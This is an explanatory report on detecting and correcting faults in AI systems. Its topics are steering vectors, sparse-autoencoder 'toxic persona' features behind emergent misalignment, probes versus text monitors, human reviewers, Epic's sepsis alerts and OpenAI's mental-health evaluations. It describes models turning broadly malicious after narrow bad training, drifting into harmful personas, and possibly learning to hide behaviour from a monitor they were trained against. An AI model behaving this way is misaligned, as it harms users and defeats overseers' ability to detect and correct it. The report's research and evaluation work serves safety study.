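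Developers can also prevent a trait by adding its vector while they train the model on new data, then removing the vector afterwards. If the data encourage flattery, the vector already supplies it, so training does less to build flattery into the model itself.

Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested this by training three open models on data that taught either flattery or the invention of facts. Without the vector, the models scored 89% to 100% for the trait they were taught. With the vector at its strongest setting, flattery fell to 28%, 60% and 76%, but invention of facts fell only to between 70% and 95%. The usual checks for damage showed none, as the text stayed coherent and scores on a general knowledge test barely changed.

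Refusals of harmful requests, however, changed a great deal. When the researchers used the vector for invented facts, the success rate of attacks on one safety test fell from 61% to 22% in the first model, from 72% to 4% in the second and from 91% to 6% in the third. The vector affected refusals more than the trait it was meant to control. Part of this effect may have been to restore refusals that the training data had weakened. The vector for flattery had mixed effects. In the largest model, the attack score fell from 67% to 61% on one test, while compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42% to 59% on another. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of the smaller changes could be due to chance.

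In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in a model's activations that represents its whole character. They had three open models answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as a lawyer or a ghost. For each model, they subtracted the average activations in these roles from the average when the model behaved normally. A model's position along the resulting direction shows how far it has moved from its usual role as a helpful assistant.

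In conversations with simulated users, coding and writing tasks kept the models close to the assistant role, while therapy-like conversations and discussions of the AI's own nature moved them away from it. Models further from the role were more likely to answer a harmful request in the next message, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But distance alone doesn't determine harm, since the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant and the demon gave more harmful replies.

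To correct this drift, Lu and colleagues set a floor for the assistant score. They raise any score below the floor up to it and leave higher scores alone, so the method interferes less with normal replies than constant steering would. In the two models they tested, it reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that told the model to adopt a harmful persona, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. They had chosen the settings using the same tests, so the effect may be smaller elsewhere. A floor set with English conversations doesn't carry over to other languages, according to *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026).

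### Locating a cause

A direction in a model's activations may correlate with a trait without causing it. To show that it plays a causal role, researchers have to change the activations along that direction and observe the result. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They studied a fault in which narrow training on bad examples makes a model malicious in general. For instance, after GPT-4o was trained on wrong advice about car maintenance, it suggested that a user who needed money rob a bank.

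The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. People can often recognise what a feature responds to. From 2.1 million features, the researchers picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the bad training. They strengthened each one in the original model to see whether it caused malicious replies, and weakened the most promising ones in the faulty models to see whether the replies stopped. Ten features passed both tests. The most powerful one responds to the speech of morally dubious characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona".

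The activity of this feature separated every malicious model in the study from every normal one. It also rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, whereas malicious replies appeared only when bad examples made up at least 25% of the health data or 75% of the code. The rise could therefore be a useful early warning. But the models trained with 5% bad examples passed the behavioural test, so an alarm at that point would show a problem in the data without proving that users would be harmed.

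The team's main repair, which didn't use the feature, was to train a model made malicious by insecure code on 120 examples of secure code. The rate of malicious replies fell to 0.1%. Training on correct health advice instead worked almost as well, lowering the rate to 0.5%. In a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour did not return fully to normal. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that an even simpler remedy is to save copies of the model during training and keep the last one from before the fault appears. This avoided 71% of cases while keeping at least 90% of the skill the training was meant to teach. Like a rollback, this method requires a test that detects the fault but no explanation of it.

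Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search for features in four open models. Bad training made 17% to 35% of the models' replies malicious, and steering a single feature could reduce this to about 1%. Only a fifth of the promising features caused malicious replies when strengthened, and features whose activity rose more during training were no more likely to do so. In two of the models, the features that were best at causing malicious replies did not reliably remove them. A feature that can produce a behaviour is therefore not always what produces it in a particular model. The online shop had the same difficulty, because both of its explanations for the false refund promises were possible causes.

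Wang and colleagues acknowledge that theirs was an easy case, because they already knew the fault, could trigger it readily and were studying a short period of training. Features can still be useful when the cause is unknown, since they make a monitor easier to inspect. *GateWatch* (Spanioli and David, 2026) built monitors as short logical rules that combine about four features on average. Across 24 tasks, the rules were right 80.5% of the time, 1.2 percentage points less than probes that used all 16,000 features. An operator can read such a rule and notice if it depends on something irrelevant.

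### Human overseers as detectors

Many alarms go to a human reviewer, who can also miss a fault or object to a correct output. Signal detection theory separates two causes of these errors: how well people can tell faulty outputs from correct ones, and how readily they object.

Suppose two radiologists check an AI system's reports on whether brain scans show a bleed. The first catches 90% of the wrong reports and rejects 30% of the correct ones. The second catches 70% and rejects 10%. A standard measure of the ability to tell them apart is

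d′ = z(share of wrong reports caught) − z(share of correct reports rejected)

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. For the first radiologist this gives 1.28 − (−0.52) = 1.80, and for the second 0.52 − (−1.28) = 1.80. They are equally good at telling right from wrong, but the first objects more readily. Asking her to be less strict would only trade one kind of error for the other. To reduce both, she needs more training or better information, such as the part of the scan on which the system relied.

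Her objections can also do harm. If 50 of 1,000 reports are wrong and every objection reverses the report, she corrects 45 errors but introduces 285, raising the total from 50 to 290. The second radiologist's objections raise it to 110. An objection should therefore lead to a second examination, at least until the reviewers are much better at spotting errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* sets a demanding standard for this kind of cooperation, which is that a person and a system together perform better than either alone.

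In the framework, successful error detection depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them and whether the available interventions work. This requires skilled and motivated people, tools that show the system's behaviour and uncertainty, and an organisation that provides enough time and clear responsibilities. For example, a radiologist who spots every error but cannot change a report prevents no harm. According to the framework, giving people responsibility without the power to intervene can create an illusion of human control.

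Different overseers also need different information. A radiologist who reviews one scan at a time may correct errors without noticing that they are becoming more common, so someone else has to track the overall error rate. The framework came from discussions at a 2025 research seminar, and experiments would have to show how much each of its conditions improves detection.

### Whether more knowledge gave better results

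Most of these studies can't be ranked against each other because they use different measures (actions read, successful attacks or points on a trait score) and test different models on different harms. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) offers a fairer comparison between methods that work on a model's text and methods that work on its activations, because it uses the same models and test data for both.

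Text monitors were the most accurate on complete replies. One text monitor and one probe both caught 92.8% of harmful replies, but the text monitor wrongly flagged 0.2% of harmless ones and the probe 6.8%. The gap narrowed when the monitors had to flag replies while the model was still writing. The same probe then caught 91% of harmful replies and wrongly flagged 1.7% of harmless ones, while the best text monitor caught 95% and wrongly flagged 5.8%. Probes also needed much less compute.

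The type of harm may matter too. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), which looked for sabotage and deception, probes beat every text monitor that saw only the model's actions, though false alarms could still be a problem in real use. Activations plausibly add more information about lies than about dangerous instructions, because a lie can look exactly like an honest answer, while dangerous instructions are visible in the reply.

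For repairs, Guan and colleagues compared three kinds of steering with ordinary preference training, which shows a model pairs of better and worse replies. Under one common attack, the original models gave harmful answers 41% of the time. Preference training reduced this to 3%, while the best steering method reduced it only to 31% and the other two had almost no effect. Steering was competitive mainly when the training examples were few and of high quality. In these experiments, and in OpenAI's repair with 120 examples, developers did not need to locate a behaviour inside the model to reduce it.

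Preference training was less durable than it first appeared. After further training on harmless data, the attack succeeded 44% of the time. In one model, a probe that blocked replies it classified as harmful reduced the average success rate of attacks from 50% to 4%, with few extra refusals of harmless requests. This test used the probe only as a filter. Training a model against a monitor can make the monitor unreliable, because the model may learn to hide the signs of a behaviour without stopping the behaviour itself.

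## Observation of deployed systems: sepsis alerts in hospitals

Laboratory tests show what a monitor can detect, but not how useful it is on a busy ward. Researchers can study this with the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Hundreds of US hospitals use it, and patients' records later show whether its predictions were correct. In this case, the AI system monitors patients rather than another model.

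### From score to treatment

Epic Systems sells the electronic record software that more than half of US hospitals use. The first version of its sepsis model, released in 2018, adds up weighted facts about a patient, such as vital signs, laboratory results and medicines, to produce a new score between 0 and 100 about every 15 minutes. According to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, the score reflects the percentage chance of sepsis in the next six hours.

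Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) studied two Houston emergency departments where the threshold was 6. When a doctor or nurse opened the chart of a patient who scored 6 or higher, a pop-up interrupted their work.

After an alert, a clinician has to examine the patient and decide whether to order blood tests, antibiotics or fluids. Each hour of delay in treatment is associated with a 4% increase in mortality. But false alarms take time away from other patients and may lead to unnecessary antibiotics. They can also upset staff. MedCity News (2021) published an account of nurses who wondered, each time a warning appeared, whether they were failing the patient.

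### The 2021 validation

Epic had reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. The area under the curve is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who didn't. A perfect model has an area of 1, and random guessing has an area of 0.5.

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations from 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis, and found an area under the ROC curve of only 0.63. With a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations (18%), of which 843 involved sepsis. Its sensitivity was therefore 33% (843/2,552) and its precision was 12% (843/6,971).

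Many of the correct alerts would have added little, because only 183 of the 843 patients they flagged had not received antibiotics promptly. Staff would have had to respond to about 38 alerts for each of those 183 patients.

Epic replied that Michigan's low threshold would be expected to produce more false positives, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. That is true, but the threshold was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended. A higher threshold would also have missed more cases, and the model was already missing two-thirds of them. The area under the curve does not depend on the threshold.

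### Why hospitals had not noticed

Part of the gap came from how Epic defined sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that the company used billing codes to identify cases, although billing practices vary between hospitals. Epic also set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened. Karandeep Singh, who led the study, said Epic had essentially trained the model to predict sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it.

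Hospitals had little information about the model's performance beyond a confidential information sheet from Epic. Singh told Contagion, in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Tool Raises Questions About Proprietary Tools*, that such a sheet is hard to trust without independent evaluation because the developer decides what to report. Many hospitals also adopt these tools without testing them on their own patients.

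Even a hospital that did test the model could have reached the wrong conclusion. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, calculated its accuracy in three ways, using the same 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan:

| Scores included | Area under the curve | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
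| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model used antibiotics as one of its inputs. When a doctor suspects sepsis and prescribes them, the score rises and can trigger an alert. If the patient's record later confirms sepsis, the hospital's log will contain a correct alert that gave the doctor no new information. When Kamran and colleagues left out such cases, the alerts had a precision of 5%. Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of all the hospitalisations, so a flagged patient was about as likely to develop it as the average patient.

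Reliance on doctors' actions doesn't explain the whole drop. Less information is available early in a hospital stay, and the performance of a simple comparison model that used no clinicians' orders also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. But the analysis shows how much a hospital can learn from the timing of alerts, since Kamran and colleagues needed only the scores and the times of treatment, not the model's formula.

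The Houston study found the same problem in 2023. If an alert counted as correct whenever the patient had sepsis at any time during the visit, precision was 31%. If sepsis had to occur within six hours after the alert, precision was 7.6%. In half of the sepsis cases with an alert, the alert came after sepsis had begun.

### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees instead of using one weighted sum, and a hospital can adjust it with its own past data. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it.

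*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the updated model on 227,091 encounters (hospital stays and emergency visits) in four US health systems. All four had adjusted the model to their own patients. To compare the health systems, the researchers found the threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases in each one.

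| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |

The new version is clearly better than the old one, which had areas of 0.65 to 0.84 and precision of 7% to 14% on the same patients. It also relies less on doctors' suspicions, since its area was still 0.80 to 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a blood culture or a lactate test, another common test for sepsis.

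The differences between sites are large. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. MetroHealth had the highest area under the curve but lower precision than Oregon, because sepsis was much rarer there. With Oregon's sepsis rate and no other change, MetroHealth's precision would have been about 50%.

Wong and colleagues suggest that sepsis is easier to predict when patients arrive with it than when it develops during a long and complicated stay. Michigan and Oregon contributed only large specialist hospitals, where more cases develop during such stays. The first version had a similar weakness. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals. In it, that version did worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common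 and patients had more complex illnesses.

The 60% sensitivity also overstates the share of all sepsis cases that the model caught. Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the study excluded patients who developed sepsis in that time. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of sepsis cases. If the model gave none of them a usable warning, it caught only about 42% of all cases there.

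The alerts were live during the study, so they may have prompted some of the tests and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis. This would make the model look more accurate. Sepsis rates did not change after the new version arrived, which suggests this effect was small.

Wong and colleagues advise hospitals to validate the model on their own patients, silence repeated alerts and plan how staff will sort true alarms from false ones. For example, a nurse could screen flagged patients at the bedside.

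### Counting patients or predictions

The precision figures in the table count each encounter once. Staff may receive many alerts about the same patient, and counting those separately gives very different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches in 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals near Boston. The hospitals had not adjusted the model to their own data, and staff did not see its scores.

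- **By hospitalisation.** For each patient with sepsis, the researchers took the highest score in the eight hours before it began. For everyone else, they took the highest score of the whole stay. The area under the curve was 0.86 and precision was 14.5%, or about six false alerts for each true one.
- **By prediction.** At every hour from the second hour after admission, they took the highest score of the past two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. The area was 0.62 and precision about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

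A small example shows how precision can fall so far. Suppose the model flags seven patients and one of them develops sepsis. Counted by hospitalisation, precision is 1/7, or 14%. But the six patients without sepsis may each be above the threshold at eight hourly checks, which makes 48 false alerts. The patient with sepsis is above it at four checks, two of them too early to count as correct. Counted by alert, precision is then 2/52, or about 4%.

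The area under the curve falls partly because counting by hospitalisation overstates the model's accuracy. Half of the patients without sepsis stayed less than five hours, so the model had little time to give them a high score by mistake. The method also ignores false alerts for sepsis patients more than eight hours before the illness began.

The fall to 0.62 may not be typical. In Wong and colleagues' four systems, the area by prediction was 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis within four hours. But those systems had adjusted the model, and Tuttle and colleagues calculated the area differently, by averaging separate values for each hour of the stay. Low precision is the more consistent finding. Precision was between 2% and 5% in all four systems for sepsis within four or 12 hours.

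Whether a hospital should count patients or alerts depends on what staff do after an alert. If the first alert puts a patient on a watch list for the rest of the stay, the hospital should count patients. If every alert interrupts a nurse, it should count alerts. In the second case, a hospital that counted patients instead would expect six false alerts for each true one but might get 24.

### What each remedy requires

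To choose a threshold, a hospital needs recorded outcomes for its own patients and an estimate of how many alerts its staff can handle. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version in the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts. A threshold of 9 caught 82% of sepsis cases but flagged 21% of all encounters. Precision, the share of flagged encounters that involved sepsis, was 11% at that threshold and never exceeded 50% at any threshold, even those that few patients reached.

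A good threshold can also become outdated. Michigan Medicine reports that sepsis alerts jumped at 24 US hospitals at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, even though the hospitals had fewer patients. Staff would have noticed the extra alerts without formal monitoring, but they would have needed patient outcomes to tell whether the alerts were false.

Silencing repeated alerts requires knowing how alerts are spread over a patient's stay. Wong and colleagues found that silencing a patient's alerts for eight hours after the first one greatly reduced the total, though precision stayed low. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same rule, the area under the curve fell from 0.62 to 0.53, little better than chance. They think patients who develop sepsis often set off a false alert early, which then silences the alerts just before sepsis begins.

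The harm may be smaller than this suggests, because an early alert could still lead a nurse to watch the patient more closely. A hospital can check how often its own silencing rule would have hidden the last warning before sepsis. If that happens often, the hospital could let an alert through when a patient's score rises sharply.

Mass General Brigham used about 250,000 past encounters to retrain the model and had to match each of the model's inputs to the hospitals' records. The retrained model's area under the curve was 0.89, slightly above the 0.84 to 0.88 that Epic found in its tests. But none of these studies compared retrained and original copies of the second version on the same patients, so they don't show how much the local data helped.

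A hospital can withdraw a model without knowing why it fails, but it needs to know whether patients would be worse off without it. A team that has built its routine around the alerts also needs something to replace them. Wong and colleagues could not test both versions of the model silently side by side because the hospitals depended on the alerts for clinical care. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study.

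Hospitals can avoid some of these difficulties by running a model silently before they rely on it, as the hospitals in Boston and at Mass General Brigham did. This lets them choose a threshold and test silencing rules before any nurse receives an alert. It also prevents alerts from influencing treatment and so changing the outcomes that the hospital uses to check the model.

Local validation takes money and skilled staff, which poorer hospitals often lack. In *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, Bielick, Awwad and colleagues (2026) argue that vendors should supply ready-made validation tools and that similar hospitals could pool data on rare conditions. They also question whether hospitals that cannot evaluate an AI system safely should use it.

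### Whether patients do better

Dutta and colleagues know of only one study that suggests better outcomes with Epic's model. After a hospital introduced the first version's alerts, the odds of death from sepsis were 44% lower than before. But the study used billing codes to identify sepsis, and alerts may lead doctors to diagnose milder cases. Suppose 20 of 100 sepsis patients die before a hospital introduces alerts. If doctors then diagnose sepsis in another 50 patients with mild cases, one of whom dies, the death rate falls from 20% to 14% even though the alerts saved no one.

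Randomised tests of sepsis alerts have had mixed results. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) describes one with 598 emergency patients, in which a warning in the patient's record came with an automatic message to a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alert and 3.0 hours without it, and patients in the alert group spent more of the following four weeks alive and out of hospital (a median of 24.1 days, compared with 22.5). The test can't separate the effect of the prediction from that of the pharmacist. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* (2026) summarises another randomised test, of an alert for septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis. About 39% of patients received early treatment with or without the alert.

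Reviews also disagree about whether the alerts help patients. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (2024) pooled 18 studies of many kinds of alert and found a 19% lower risk of death when alerts were used. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, found no demonstrated effect on adults' treatment, length of stay or mortality, and rated much of the evidence weak.

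How an alert reaches staff may explain some of the differences. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (2024) reports lower mortality after a hospital system introduced a different model, COMPOSER, which sent its alerts to nurses. The nurses passed about 55% of the alerts on to doctors, and patients whose nurses did so were more likely to get antibiotics in time. An emergency doctor may have up to 20 patients and can miss an alert that appears only in an open chart.

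The second version of Epic's model predicts sepsis better than the first, but whether it saves more lives is still unknown. Neither Wong and colleagues nor Dutta and colleagues measured its effect on patients.

### Systems with no agreed right answer

Even for sepsis, whether a patient counts as a case depends on the definition. Dutta and colleagues applied three established definitions to the same 198,494 encounters. The definition most common in research gave 5,832 cases, one for public health surveillance gave 3,881, and one based on the hospital quality reporting standard gave 2,366. The model's area under the curve was 0.89, 0.85 and 0.94 respectively. Still, each definition is a fixed rule, so two teams that apply it to the same records should get the same cases.

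An open-ended system usually has no such rule. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to summarise patients' records, and one summary leaves out an old reaction to penicillin. One doctor may call this a dangerous error, while another may consider it irrelevant to a visit about a sprained ankle. The patient's later health won't show which doctor was right, because most omissions never cause harm. Bielick and colleagues say that outcomes are particularly difficult to define for language models, and report that only 5% of 519 evaluations of them in healthcare used real patient data.

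The sepsis studies therefore can't show how well a hospital could monitor such summaries. Calculating sensitivity requires a full count of sepsis cases, but nobody has a full count of misleading summaries. The studies also test a single number for a single illness, while a summary can be wrong in ways nobody thought to list.

The choice of unit also matters for summaries. If 0.5% of summaries are misleading, a doctor who reads 20 a day has a 63% chance of reading at least one misleading summary within ten working days.

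## Observation of deployed systems: chatbot users in mental distress

A chatbot's reply to someone in distress is hard to judge because experts may disagree about it and the developer rarely learns what happened to the person afterwards. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how OpenAI measured such replies and changed them in an October 3, 2025 update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model. The company prepared the update with more than 170 mental health experts.

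### Five steps that depend on one definition

OpenAI followed five steps:

1. Define the problem by mapping the kinds of potential harm.
2. Begin to measure it with tests, real conversations and user research.
3. Ask outside mental health and safety experts to review the definitions and policies.
4. Reduce the risk by training the model further and changing the product.
5. Keep measuring, and correct what has not worked.

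The definitions are behaviour taxonomies for three areas: psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on AI. Each taxonomy describes the signs that place a conversation in the category, and what good and bad replies look like. The emotional reliance taxonomy, for example, separates healthy use from signs of attachment to the chatbot at the expense of the user's relationships, well-being or obligations.

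Every later measurement depends on both descriptions. Suppose a grader finds 1,000 conversations with signs of mania, and the model replies badly in 100 of them, a rate of 10%. If OpenAI then widens the definition to include milder signs, and this adds 1,000 conversations with only 20 bad replies, the rate falls to 6%, even though the model is the same and the grader has found more bad replies. OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones for this reason. It could avoid the problem by regrading a sample of old conversations under the new definition.

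The taxonomies also guide the training, so a mistake in them would affect both the model and its evaluation. If a taxonomy rewarded every mention of a crisis line, training would make the model mention crisis lines more often, and the grader would score this as an improvement. OpenAI gave no figures for eating disorders or other harms outside its three areas.

Some product changes required less knowledge than retraining did. Reminding users to take a break during a long session requires little more than measuring the session's length. OpenAI also moved sensitive conversations to safer models, which requires recognising distress but not describing the ideal reply.

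### Counting people in distress

OpenAI estimated how common each kind of distress was in a given week:

| | Share of active users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicide | 0.15% (explicit indicators of potential planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

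These small shares represent many people. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, estimate that roughly 1.2 million users a week show indicators of suicidal planning or intent. In a user base of the same size, 0.07% is about 560,000 people.

Almost all users fall outside each category, so a slightly looser definition can add many of them. If a new rule included one more user in every 2,000, the estimate for psychosis or mania would rise from 0.07% to 0.12%, an increase of about 70% with no change in anyone's health. A grader's false alarms also inflate the estimate, as they do for other rare harms, and OpenAI accepts some of them to find more real cases.

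A monthly share would be higher than a weekly one unless the same people showed signs of distress every week. The two figures for suicide use different definitions, so their ratio would be meaningless. The three shares of users cannot be added, because one person may show several kinds of distress.

### Three measures of improvement

OpenAI evaluated the update in three ways:

| | Psychosis and mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
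|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in non-compliant replies in real use, compared with GPT-5 in August | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in undesired replies to hard conversations according to clinicians, compared with GPT-4o | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Compliant replies on a deliberately hard automated test, August and October versions of GPT-5 | 27% → 92% | 77% → 91% | 50% → 97% |

The measurements from real use, or production traffic, are the closest to what users experienced. But OpenAI published only the percentage falls, not the rates. A 65% fall could be from 10% to 3.5%, which is 65,000 fewer bad replies per million relevant ones, or from 1% to 0.35%, which is 6,500 fewer.

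Clinicians saw a smaller improvement, even though they compared the update with GPT-4o, an older model that OpenAI had already corrected for flattery. OpenAI had earlier reported that GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer non-ideal replies than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. If that reduction and the later 65% reduction applied to the same conversations, the total reduction from GPT-4o would be about 74% (1 − 0.75 × 0.35), compared with the 39% that clinicians found for psychosis and mania. The clinicians may have seen harder conversations, or objected to replies that the taxonomy allows.

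The automated tests show the largest gains, but they are the weakest evidence about ordinary use. Like the Challenging Prompts test, they focus on cases that existing models handled badly, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The August model's score of 27% is therefore not its success rate with real users. The tests also target the old model's weaknesses, and the new model may have different ones.

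OpenAI has since made the tests for mental health and emotional reliance part of its standard checks before release, according to its system card for GPT-5.1. Later models can still do worse than earlier ones. GPT-5.4, for example, encouraged emotional reliance more often than GPT-5.2 did.

### What clinicians disagree about

When clinicians judged whether a reply was desirable, they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. Some of that agreement would happen by chance. If two clinicians each approved 80% of replies at random, they would agree on 68% of them (0.8² + 0.2²). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

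kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With 74% observed agreement, kappa would be 0.06/0.32, or 0.19, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If the clinicians approved only half the replies, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 74% agreement would give a kappa of 0.48. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), the AI grader agreed with experts on 78% to 87% of simulated counselling conversations, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39.

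Disagreement among clinicians limits what meeting a target can show. If two clinicians disagree about 26% of a model's replies, one of them objects to each of those replies, so both can approve at most 74%. A score of 97% can show that the model complies with OpenAI's taxonomy, but not that clinicians in general would approve 97% of its replies.

Random errors that cause clinicians to disagree can also make a large improvement look modest. Suppose the true share of bad replies falls from 30% to 10%, and each clinician misjudges 15% of replies at random. Two such clinicians would agree 74.5% of the time, about as often as OpenAI's did. They would report a fall from 36% to 22%, a reduction of 39%, when the true reduction is 67%.

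But much of the disagreement may not be random. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies on eight five-point scales after a joint training session. Depending on the scale, only 9% to 30% of the variation in ratings reflected differences between the replies. The psychiatrists disagreed most about hallucinations, suicidal thoughts and self-harm, and least about attention disorders, although the gap was modest.

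Interviews revealed some of the reasons for the disagreement. One psychiatrist gave high marks for setting boundaries only if the reply reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. Few replies did, and this psychiatrist gave 92% of all replies a 2 out of 5. A second psychiatrist was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. When the second gave a 4, the first almost always gave a 2. The average of 3 reflects neither standard, and asking more psychiatrists would not settle which one is right. The developer has to choose a standard and write it into the taxonomy.

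A precise standard makes ratings more consistent. Bentley and colleagues asked trained clinicians to rate 90 simulated conversations about suicide risk using 30 specific items, such as whether the chatbot gave suitable crisis resources. Pairs of clinicians chose the same rating out of four about 83% of the time, and their chance-corrected agreement was 0.77. Agreement between an AI judge and the clinicians' majority view was slightly higher, at 0.81.

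Even so, the most common disagreement was between the two ends of the scale, "best practice" and "high potential for harm". The four AI judges that the team tried missed 15% to 23% of the replies that clinicians had rated as potentially very harmful. All the clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that ran the study, so a more varied group might agree less. Agreement that a reply contains a crisis number also does not show that the number helps.

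### Risk that builds up over a conversation

A reply that looks supportive on its own can contribute to harm when it is part of a pattern. If a user with mania describes an ambitious plan, one encouraging reply may be harmless, but ten in a row could strengthen a delusion.

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine chatbots with simulated users. Each user combined one of five vulnerabilities, such as depression or psychosis, with one of six aims, such as seeking approval for a risky action. An AI model played the users in conversations of up to ten exchanges, and another model scored the chatbots' replies. Replies became more concerning as conversations went on, most steeply with users who had mania or psychosis. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except for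 xAI's Grok. When the researchers replaced a single concerning reply early in a conversation, the exchanges that followed became safer.

The simulated users were trying to provoke bad replies, so the University of Oxford, which helped lead the study, warns against treating the results as rates of bad replies in ordinary use. The scores are also imprecise. When two clinicians rated the same exchange, their scores correlated at only 0.41, and the AI judge's scores correlated with a clinician's at 0.49.

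OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to notice warning signs spread over a conversation. It also introduces safety summaries, short notes about earlier conversations that ChatGPT uses only when there is a serious safety concern. If a user mentions on Monday that they want to die, and on Thursday asks an ordinary-looking question about medicines, the note can change how ChatGPT answers.

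In OpenAI's tests, safe replies in long conversations about suicide and self-harm improved by 50%. When the risk was spread across several conversations, they improved by 39%. OpenAI does not give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. Accuracy matters here because a false note about suicidal thoughts could affect replies to someone who never had them.

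Outside tests show uneven progress. 404 Media reports on a study of 116-turn conversations about delusional beliefs, in which GPT-4o was among the riskiest models and GPT-5.2 among the safest. In *Beyond Simulations* (2026), however, GPT-5.2 gave harmful replies in 29% of tests on self-harm and suicide, compared with 12% for GPT-5 and 44% for GPT-5.1. A model may have become better at resisting delusions but worse at handling direct requests for harmful information. JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* summarises another study, in which all three tested versions of ChatGPT often replied inappropriately or only partly appropriately, though GPT-5 did better than the free product that most people used.

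### From better replies to less harm

All these measurements concern what chatbots write. To conclude that OpenAI's update reduced harm, one must also assume that the better replies make users safer.

A reply can follow every rule and still fail the person. One of the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study pointed out that a safe reply may be so cold or generic that the person closes the chat and doesn't try again. Compliance would then rise while fewer people found help. Other harms can occur without a bad reply. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* lists compulsive use, lost sleep and withdrawal from other people. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained companionship with chatbots to lower well-being through less contact with people, but finds no direct link between how intensively people used a chatbot and their later well-being. Its survey can't rule out other causes.

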